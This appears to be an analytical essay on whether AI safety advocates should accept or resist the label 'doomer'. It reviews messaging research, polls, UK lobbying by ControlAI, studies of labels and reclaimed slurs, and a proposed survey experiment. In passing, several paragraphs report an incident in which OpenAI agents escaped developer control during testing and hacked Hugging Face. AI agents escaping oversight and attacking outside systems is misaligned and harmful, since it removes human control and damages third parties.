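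People who adopt the word also can't control what others mean by it. Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told Shapira that he dislikes "doomer" and tries not to spread it, but thinks fighting it is hopeless. Stewart and Shapira were both annoyed by an essay in which, by their account, Dario Amodei defined "doomerism" as the belief that doom is inevitable and called it quasi-religious. Stewart, who puts the chance of doom at 75%, said he would just be relaxing if he thought it was inevitable. Amodei had been using the word against people more worried than he was, and AFP later counted him among the doomers too.

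How much the label hurts someone also depends on where they work. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarizing a podcast interview, writes that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, where it suggests somebody who would have vetoed the Industrial Revolution. Technical safety researchers seem to escape some of this, partly because pioneers like Hinton share their worries. The label probably won't help a young engineer find investors, though a podcaster can use it to build an audience.

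### Talking plainly about extinction

Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, wants advocates to say what they fear, whatever anyone calls them. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, which he published in June 2025, argues that listeners notice shame and will treat the fear of extinction as embarrassing if the speaker does. Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

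Soares applies the same argument to SB 1047. He had advised friends drafting the bill to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for rules strong enough to prevent it. After the veto, one of them told him that events had proved the advice wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a little more dilution might have saved it. Soares thought it had been too mild. He pointed to Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would put America behind China, and to JD Vance, who said it would entrench the big technology companies. Both were treating AI as an ordinary industry, which Soares thought the drafters had encouraged. He argued that people who really believed everyone was going to die would not ask for annual reports, so a listener would find the request "fishy." Soares concedes that he and his friend each interpreted the episode to fit what they already believed, and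 that it does not favor either view.

His account leaves out the bill's audits and shutdown rule. Cruz and Vance had no say in the outcome. Newsom did, and he took the danger seriously. He signed the weaker SB 53 that September, as the drafter's theory would have predicted. But Soares would not consider a reporting law much of a success. He recalls telling the drafters that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but would do more for public debate, though he says hindsight may have altered his memory. One critic pointed out that investors and AI companies had led the campaign against SB 1047, and asked him which opponents would have supported the bill if it had been stronger. Soares replied that he had wanted a differently designed bill that was openly about extinction, not the same bill with extra restrictions.

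Soares cites the early praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky, as evidence that candor works. Of the roughly seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The drafter of SB 1047 found such endorsements surprising, but pointed out that success in 2025 doesn't show bluntness would have worked in 2023. Most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would endorse it in public. Their public silence is stronger evidence than the praise about whether politicians will act on blunt warnings.

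In September 2026 Cruz himself called the risk "scary as hell." More than 100 million people had just seen Coxon's resignation post. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with two earlier resignation posts. Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, drew about a million, although Sharma had warned that "the world is in peril." Bluntness alone therefore can't explain the response to Coxon. Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centres had made people more receptive, since polls showed opinion turning against the centres in February and March, just as Sharma was leaving. Lichtenberg's other explanation is a cascade, in which people come to believe a claim, whether true or false, because they keep seeing it repeated.

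### Jobs, children and weapons

If hearing about electricity bills made people more willing to listen to warnings about extinction, advocates might do better to start with the bills. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) recommend something close to that in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They take extinction seriously, but argue that people shut out reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage most with dangers they can imagine happening to themselves. People rarely searched online for "AI regulation" until August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

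In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages and asked which was most compelling and which was least. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about extinction came last. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in between, and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. That gives some support to advocates who prefer to talk about national security.

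A forced-choice test shows which message people prefer, but not whether the losing message puts anyone off or whether the winning one would make anyone call a legislator. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political issue, and many thought retraining was their own responsibility. The test also compared topics, so it provides no evidence about the word "doomer."

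Soares objects that listeners notice when advocates talk about one danger while worrying about another. His objection doesn't apply to advocates who care about children's safety for its own sake, but it does apply to those who would lose interest as soon as chatbots became harmless to teenagers. Trippenbach and colleagues say openly that they want everyday worries to create demand for rules against larger risks, and an opponent could quote that as proof of a trick. Reframing would also undermine Adelstein's reply to Sacks that the donors and the public worry about different things, because that will no longer be true if groups with the same donors start campaigning on jobs.

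Advocates worried about extinction also risk winning a law that doesn't address it, because a rule about companion chatbots may do nothing about a laboratory training a dangerous model. Critics like Lennard, who want action on data centres and military AI now, would not see that as a problem. Talk of national security has another drawback, because it invites comparison with China. When asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, since China might not pause as well.

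### Leicht's case against a mass movement

In September 2025 some advocates wanted to go beyond messaging and organize the public. Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that this would hurt them. A popular movement would tie respectable policy groups to "perceived crackpot protesters," he wrote, and opponents would blame the groups for whatever the protesters did. Research on environmental campaigns suggests that radicals can help moderates, but only if the public can tell them apart. Leicht doubted that the public could do so when the same donors fund both. A movement also needs simple, lasting demands, whereas AI safety experts keep changing theirs as the technology changes.

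Leicht also fears that organizing would make real support look fake. He thinks senators removed the moratorium on state AI laws partly because they believed opposition to it was spontaneous. Supporters of a movement answer that votes count no matter who mobilized the voters. Leicht replies that politicians care about a few thousand activists mainly as a sign of what millions of others think, and that activists recruited by a foundation are a poor sign. He prefers narrow groups with a natural constituency, such as the youth group Encode, which has worked on laws against sexual images of children.

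Not all advocates took this advice. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that safety groups were approaching science educators and other online creators, including the hosts of the YouTube channel Veritasium. Shapira gave his talk about Doom Debates at a fellowship that funds and trains such creators. By September, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) was describing a wave of posts that accused people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign. That looks like what Leicht predicted, but Sacks had made much the same accusation in 2025, so avoiding a mass movement might not have spared advocates from it.

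### Labels for the other side

Johnston responded by asking who was promoting the accusers. Johnston granted that well-funded safety groups deserve skepticism, but argued that industry insiders and political groups were spreading the story for their own reasons. Other advocates have looked for a word to match "doomer." Suggestions include "vroomers," "sunnysiders" and "AI maniacs," but "AI risk denier" has caught on the most. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) appeared in The Nation in the week after Coxon's resignation.

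"Denier" gets its force from the comparison with climate change, where the evidence is overwhelming. When advocates discussed the term some years ago, one objected that the evidence on AI was far too thin for the comparison. Another replied that hundreds of experts had called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, and that the people who dismissed the risk outright were the ones claiming certainty. Futrelle had more evidence to cite, because over the summer OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped its control during testing and hacked the company Hugging Face. Outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had taken part. Anyone who still says that AI systems can't escape their developers' control is denying something that happened. Someone who accepts all this and puts the risk of extinction at 1% is not denying anything, but will probably be called a denier too,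 much as supporters of a modest reporting law get called doomers.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller wants advocates to condemn the people who build advanced AI as evil. He argues that parents who believed someone was endangering their children would not treat that person as a respected colleague, so advocates who stay friendly with AI developers seem not to mean what they say. Some who share Miller's alarm would condemn the work but not the person, because a person called evil has little reason to listen. Miller answers that a decade of polite conversation has failed. An alignment researcher at OpenAI told him that the tactic would not persuade its targets, and compared it to the animal rights group PETA's campaigns for veganism.

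Miller's critics have a good example in the events of September 2026, when Coxon's warning carried weight partly because researchers still at Anthropic backed it up. Miller would welcome whistleblowers, but people who expect contempt from the safety side may be slower to help it. Harsh language can also get advocates blamed for what strangers do. After an attack on Altman's property, the engineer John Alioto argued on Shapira's show, *Doom Debates!*, that Yudkowsky's "violent rhetoric" had helped create the moment. Shapira completely disagreed.

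Moral criticism doesn't always end a conversation. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, calls Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and jokes that only California law prevents a duel. But Alexander answers Pinker's arguments first, and bases the charge on particular statements, such as Pinker's doubts in 2022 that larger models would overcome GPT-3's failures at simple sums. He writes that he would like to read Pinker's words back to him on a stage and ask "Really?" after each sentence. Pinker's long reply in November began, under the heading "Really? Really?", by quoting a scenario Alexander had co-written in which AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Neither man was gentle, but each attacked something the other had written, which is harder to do with a label like "denier."

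### The facts in dispute

Whether advocates should reject the label "doomer" depends partly on its effect, which researchers could test. Rejecting it is worth the trouble if people trust a speaker less after hearing the word than after hearing a neutral description of the same views. If they don't, Ruby is still right about good manners, but advocates have more urgent things to do. A test would have to keep the message the same and change only the label, because listeners who reject talk of extinction may distrust the speaker whatever the label.

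Soares and the drafter of SB 1047 disagree about whether blunt talk of extinction drives lawmakers away. Private praise can't settle this, because lawmakers vote in public. People who would rather talk about jobs and children need to know whether the supporters they win that way will also back rules against catastrophe. Shapira's approach depends on whether adopting an insult weakens it among outsiders as well as friends. It also depends on whether this works for a word that describes an opinion, since a person can be told to give up an opinion.

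## What the evidence says about lawmakers and voters

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares "doomer" with a neutral name for the same person, so claims that the word ruins an advocate's credibility or makes no difference are guesses. But psychologists have studied how people respond in two similar cases, when a headline calls an accusation a "conspiracy theory" and when a campaigner fits an unflattering stereotype.

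### Labels and stereotypes

Like "doomer," "conspiracy theory" is often a way to dismiss a claim without answering it. Wood (2016), in *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy*, expected the term to make claims less believable and ran two online experiments with Americans. In the first, 150 people rated the likelihood of various plots and cover-ups from 1 to 5. Some saw them called "conspiracy theories" and others saw them called "ideas." The average rating for the speculative plots was 2.46 in both groups. The label also made no significant difference to ratings of five real episodes, such as the government's secret mind-control experiments.

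People might already have made up their minds about such things, so Wood invented a scandal for the second experiment. In it, 802 people read a news story about a Canadian party accused of using public money for its re-election campaign. The headline referred to "conspiracy theories" for half of them and "corruption allegations" for the rest. The "conspiracy theories" group gave the accusations an average of 4.81 on a 7-point scale of how believable and worth considering they were, and the other group gave them 4.89. Chance could easily explain that gap. With that many participants, Wood had an 80% chance of detecting even a small effect.

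This is mildly reassuring for safety advocates, but "doomer" describes a person rather than an idea. Wood suggests that people may find conspiracy theories intriguing and still think badly of conspiracy theorists, whom films tend to portray as paranoid. The participants also answered anonymously, whereas a legislator who sides with a "doomer" does so in public.

A later survey of 1,000 Americans about the Kennedy assassination did find an effect. Merely mentioning the term "conspiracy theory" changed little, but belief in a plot was much lower when the question was worded to dismiss it as "just another conspiracy theory." However, this wording also reversed the question, so agreeing with it meant rejecting the plot. Some people agree with almost any survey statement, which could explain part of the drop even if the label had no effect.

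The label may also result from disbelief. PsyPost's *Psychology study explores how labeling an idea a conspiracy theory* describes four studies in which Karen Douglas and colleagues explored whether people call an idea a conspiracy theory because they already find it hard to believe. If people use "doomer" for the same reason, finding that those who use the word distrust safety advocates would not show that the word caused the distrust.

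Research on stereotypes gives advocates more reason to worry. *The Ironic Impact of Activists* (2013), by Nadia Bashir and colleagues, reports that Americans and Canadians tend to picture feminists and environmentalists as militant and eccentric. In a later experiment, described by Jarrett (2014) in *Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists*, students read about a feminist who either went to rallies or raised money through social events, then read an article about the obstacles women face, supposedly by the same feminist. Those who read about the rally-goer were less inclined to act for women's rights themselves. The effect was much the same when 140 Americans recruited online read about an environmentalist, and it arose partly because they did not want to be associated with him.

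In an environmental version of the experiment, a third group read a profile that did not mention activism. Pacific Standard reports that the militant environmentalist motivated people less than either the milder environmentalist or the man with no stated cause, so the damage seems to have come from militancy rather than environmentalism itself. If "doomer" makes people imagine a fanatic, it could do similar harm, and an advocate who plainly isn't one might undo some of it. But Bashir and colleagues described their activists' behavior, which gives readers much more information than one word does, and they measured only what people said they intended to do.

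### What the polls measure

Most American voters want AI regulated, after more than three years of talk about "doomers." The clearest figures come from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. Support for standards was 77% among Republicans and 82% among Democrats.

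The institute, which wants advanced AI regulated, wrote the questionnaire. The proposed standards would prevent AI from being used to make bioweapons or from evading human control, which few people would oppose. Support for oversight varied with the question, falling to 59% for national-security testing of the most capable models. Respondents came from opt-in online panels, and the institute weighted their answers to match the electorate. The stated margin of error was 4.2 points.

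Other pollsters have found similar attitudes. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents held this view.

None of this shows that voters are immune to the labels. The AI Policy Institute asked respondents to choose between policies and included objections such as slower innovation, but didn't tell them who supported each policy. A voter who likes mandatory standards may like them less after seeing an advertisement that says doomers wrote them. The labels may also have lowered support before the survey. Everyone surveyed had lived through the same years of public argument, so there is no comparison group to show whether the 78% would have been higher without the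 labels.

On preemption, only 16% of the institute's respondents would bar states from regulating AI. Another 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and 50% would let them act until Congress passes a law. This last group is less opposed to preemption than it may look, because it could accept a federal law that replaced state rules, as the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have proposed. *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026), from the Institute for Family Studies, cites three of that organization's own polls from 2025, which found overwhelming opposition to preemption in both parties, though the organization also campaigns on the issue.

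Voters can also favor a policy without caring much about it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite June 2025 surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change or unemployment. A legislator who votes against a popular AI bill may therefore lose very little support. Interest has probably grown since then, and 74% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue.

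### Asking British politicians to sign

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has spoken bluntly to many politicians about extinction. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings she gave in the United Kingdom between September 2024 and February 2026. She met politicians in 126 of them and only their staff in the other 14. About 42% were with members of the House of Commons, 35% with members of the House of Lords, and the rest with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

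García Martínez asked each politician to support a four-sentence statement, which begins by reporting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. Some staffers and members of Parliament who saw it told ControlAI, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. García Martínez says the first ten were the hardest to get, and that after 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing her to their colleagues.

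The early advisers were clearly wrong, and their mistake matters because the SB 1047 drafter who argued with Soares had made a similar judgment about American legislators. But ControlAI did not try a version of the statement without "extinction," so its campaign can't show whether the word gained or lost signatures.

By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed the campaign's statement, about 9% of all UK parliamentarians, according to an evaluation by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum. Of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI, about 48.5% signed. That is a high rate for a strange subject, but politicians who found the subject ridiculous probably never agreed to a meeting. Those who met ControlAI and declined to sign may have disliked the talk of extinction, the proposed regulation or signing statements in general.

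The evaluators compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judged its recruitment among the fastest. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to win over 246 parliamentarians. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 members of Parliament in about a year. The ranking is rough because the evaluators chose the eight for variety and the campaigns asked for very different commitments. The ranking also depends on when ControlAI started. The evaluation counts 16 months from December 2024, but García Martínez says the briefings began in September 2024. Counting from then would lower the rate from about eight signatures a month to six.

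Both accounts come from people who want the campaign to succeed. García Martínez works for ControlAI, and the evaluators belong to a community that some ControlAI staff founded. The evaluators disclose this and say that ControlAI commented on their draft. The signatures are public, so self-reporting casts more doubt on the explanations of why politicians signed than on the total.

Signing also required fairly little commitment. Signatories attribute the concern about extinction to other people and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. Someone who thought the risk was 2%, like the engineer in the earlier example, could sign comfortably. When a member of Parliament proposed an amendment giving ministers emergency powers to shut down data centres and AI systems, 11 members co-sponsored it, which is stronger evidence of how they might vote.

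The results may not apply to the United States, where AI companies are spending heavily on elections and the President calls the danger a hoax. Over a third of the briefings were with members of the House of Lords, who are not elected. ControlAI has also briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices, but the evaluation includes no similar list of American signatories, and members of Congress praised Soares's book only in private.

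### How voters respond to warnings

Americans do not generally object to the word "extinction" either. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of the public agreed in 2023 with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about extinction, and 26% disagreed. Among those who disagreed, the most common objection was that other problems mattered more, which 36% mentioned. A softer word than "extinction" would not necessarily have changed their minds.

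Soares has also tested his own approach. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard book talk. Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 raised their estimate of the risk, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the shift because people chose from broad ranges. The average rose by only about six points.

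Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. So the talk did not drive newcomers away, at least not those willing to spend an evening listening to the co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The study had no comparison group, and the second survey came straight after the event, when people may have felt some pressure to agree.

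*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups that Engagious, a research firm, held with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to show which lines they like. In July, participants heard a script saying that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

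The full story of how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face came out before the August sessions. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the incident, and conservatives began to find catastrophic risks plausible. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Several brought up *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Critics of doomers usually mention these films to make the fear look silly, but here the films seem to have helped people understand it.

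Engagious gives no sample sizes, so the "sizable persuasive effect" it reports could rest on a few dozen people. It also changed the script in other ways between rounds. For the August version, it added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing. The incident probably accounted for much of the effect, given how people reacted to it, but the test can't separate its influence from that of the other changes.

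The results fit neither side of the advocates' argument about messaging very well. Engagious recommends starting with jobs, children and data centres, as Trippenbach and colleagues would, then moving on to catastrophe, as Soares would. Participants in July supported specific rules whether or not they feared catastrophe, so a group that only wants incident reporting may not need to mention extinction. Conservatives preferred the specific rules to "more regulation" in general. They also distrusted the kind of authority that ControlAI invokes in the first sentence of its British statement, which is another reason for Americans to be careful about copying it.

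### Taking over an insult

The research on reclaiming insults is more encouraging for people like Shapira, who call themselves doomers, but it concerns slurs, which are a different kind of word. In *The Reappropriation of Stigmatizing Labels* (2013), Adam Galinsky and colleagues report ten experiments on people who apply a slur for their own group to themselves. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How To Defuse a Hateful Slur*, the experiments began with volunteers naming a slur for their own group, then recalling a time when the group had been either powerful or powerless. Those who remembered power were more willing to use the slur for themselves. A similar experiment found that the group's power had this effect but the individual's did not.

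In other experiments, people felt more powerful after calling themselves by a slur for their group, and observers saw both them and the group as more powerful. Observers then judged the word less negative. The effect appeared for insults such as "queer" but not for plain descriptions such as "woman."

How people react to a reclaimed label also depends on whether they understand the motive. In *Taming Uncivil Discourse*, Gibson, Epstein and Magarian (2020) studied The Slants, an Asian American rock band that took its name from a slur. They surveyed a national sample and an additional group of Americans of East Asian descent, and varied whether they described the band as Asian. People who thought the band was trying to reclaim the word found it less insulting.

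Reclaiming a word can still hurt the person who does it. Kellogg Insight's *To Reclaim a Slur or Reject It?* (2026) reports seven studies by Gloria Cheng, Jennifer Whitson and Cynthia Wang that compared saying "I am" the slur with saying "I am not." Reclaiming weakened the word more, but observers liked the speaker less and were less willing to hire or promote them. In one study, participants who chatted online with someone called Minji were less likely to want her as a leader if her blog title reclaimed, rather than rejected, a slur against Asians. The backlash came mostly from people who think existing social hierarchies are fair.

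One of the seven studies used an invented ethnic group and an invented slur, so the effect does not seem to require a long history of abuse. But the group was still ethnic, and nobody can be argued out of their ethnicity. Someone who says "I am a doomer" seems to be reporting a forecast, so listeners may take the word as a description and miss any attempt to reclaim it. Galinsky and colleagues found no effect for descriptions. Safety advocates with billionaire donors may also get less credit for defying the powerful than a stigmatized minority would.

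Even if "doomer" became harmless, safety bills might not gain any votes. These experiments measured how people felt about words, groups and speakers, not whether they adopted the speaker's opinion on a law. Shapira can probably tolerate being liked less, but a witness with ten minutes to persuade a skeptical committee has more to lose.

### An experiment on the label itself

Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether the word "doomer" lowers support for a law. They would show three randomly chosen groups of voters the same testimony in favor of a law requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. Each group would be told the witness's name, which would stay the same, and that the witness is a computer scientist. The introduction would add the label "AI doomer" for one group, "AI safety advocate" for another, and no label for the third. Everyone would then say whether they supported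 the law and how much they trusted the witness.

The main comparison should be between "doomer" and "advocate," because an audience would learn from either label that the witness has taken a side. If both labels reduced support for the witness by about the same amount relative to the unlabelled expert, the loss would come from taking a side, and changing the name would not help much.

The groups would have to be large. Suppose 50% support the law when an "advocate" testifies, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 45% when a "doomer" does. They accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists and want an 80% chance of catching a real one. The standard formula turns those two choices into the numbers 1.96 and 0.84, and gives the people needed in each group as:

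n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ (0.50 − 0.45)²

That is 7.84 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,560 people per group and 4,680 in all. A survey the size of the AI Policy Institute's, split three ways, could reliably detect only a fall of about 11 points or more. Even the larger experiment would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, so finding no difference would rule out a large effect but not a smaller one that could matter in a close election.

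Testing lawmakers would be harder because the United States has only about 7,400 state legislators, and three groups of 1,560 would require nearly two-thirds of them. Researchers could recruit a few hundred, but they would learn only whether the word has a large effect.
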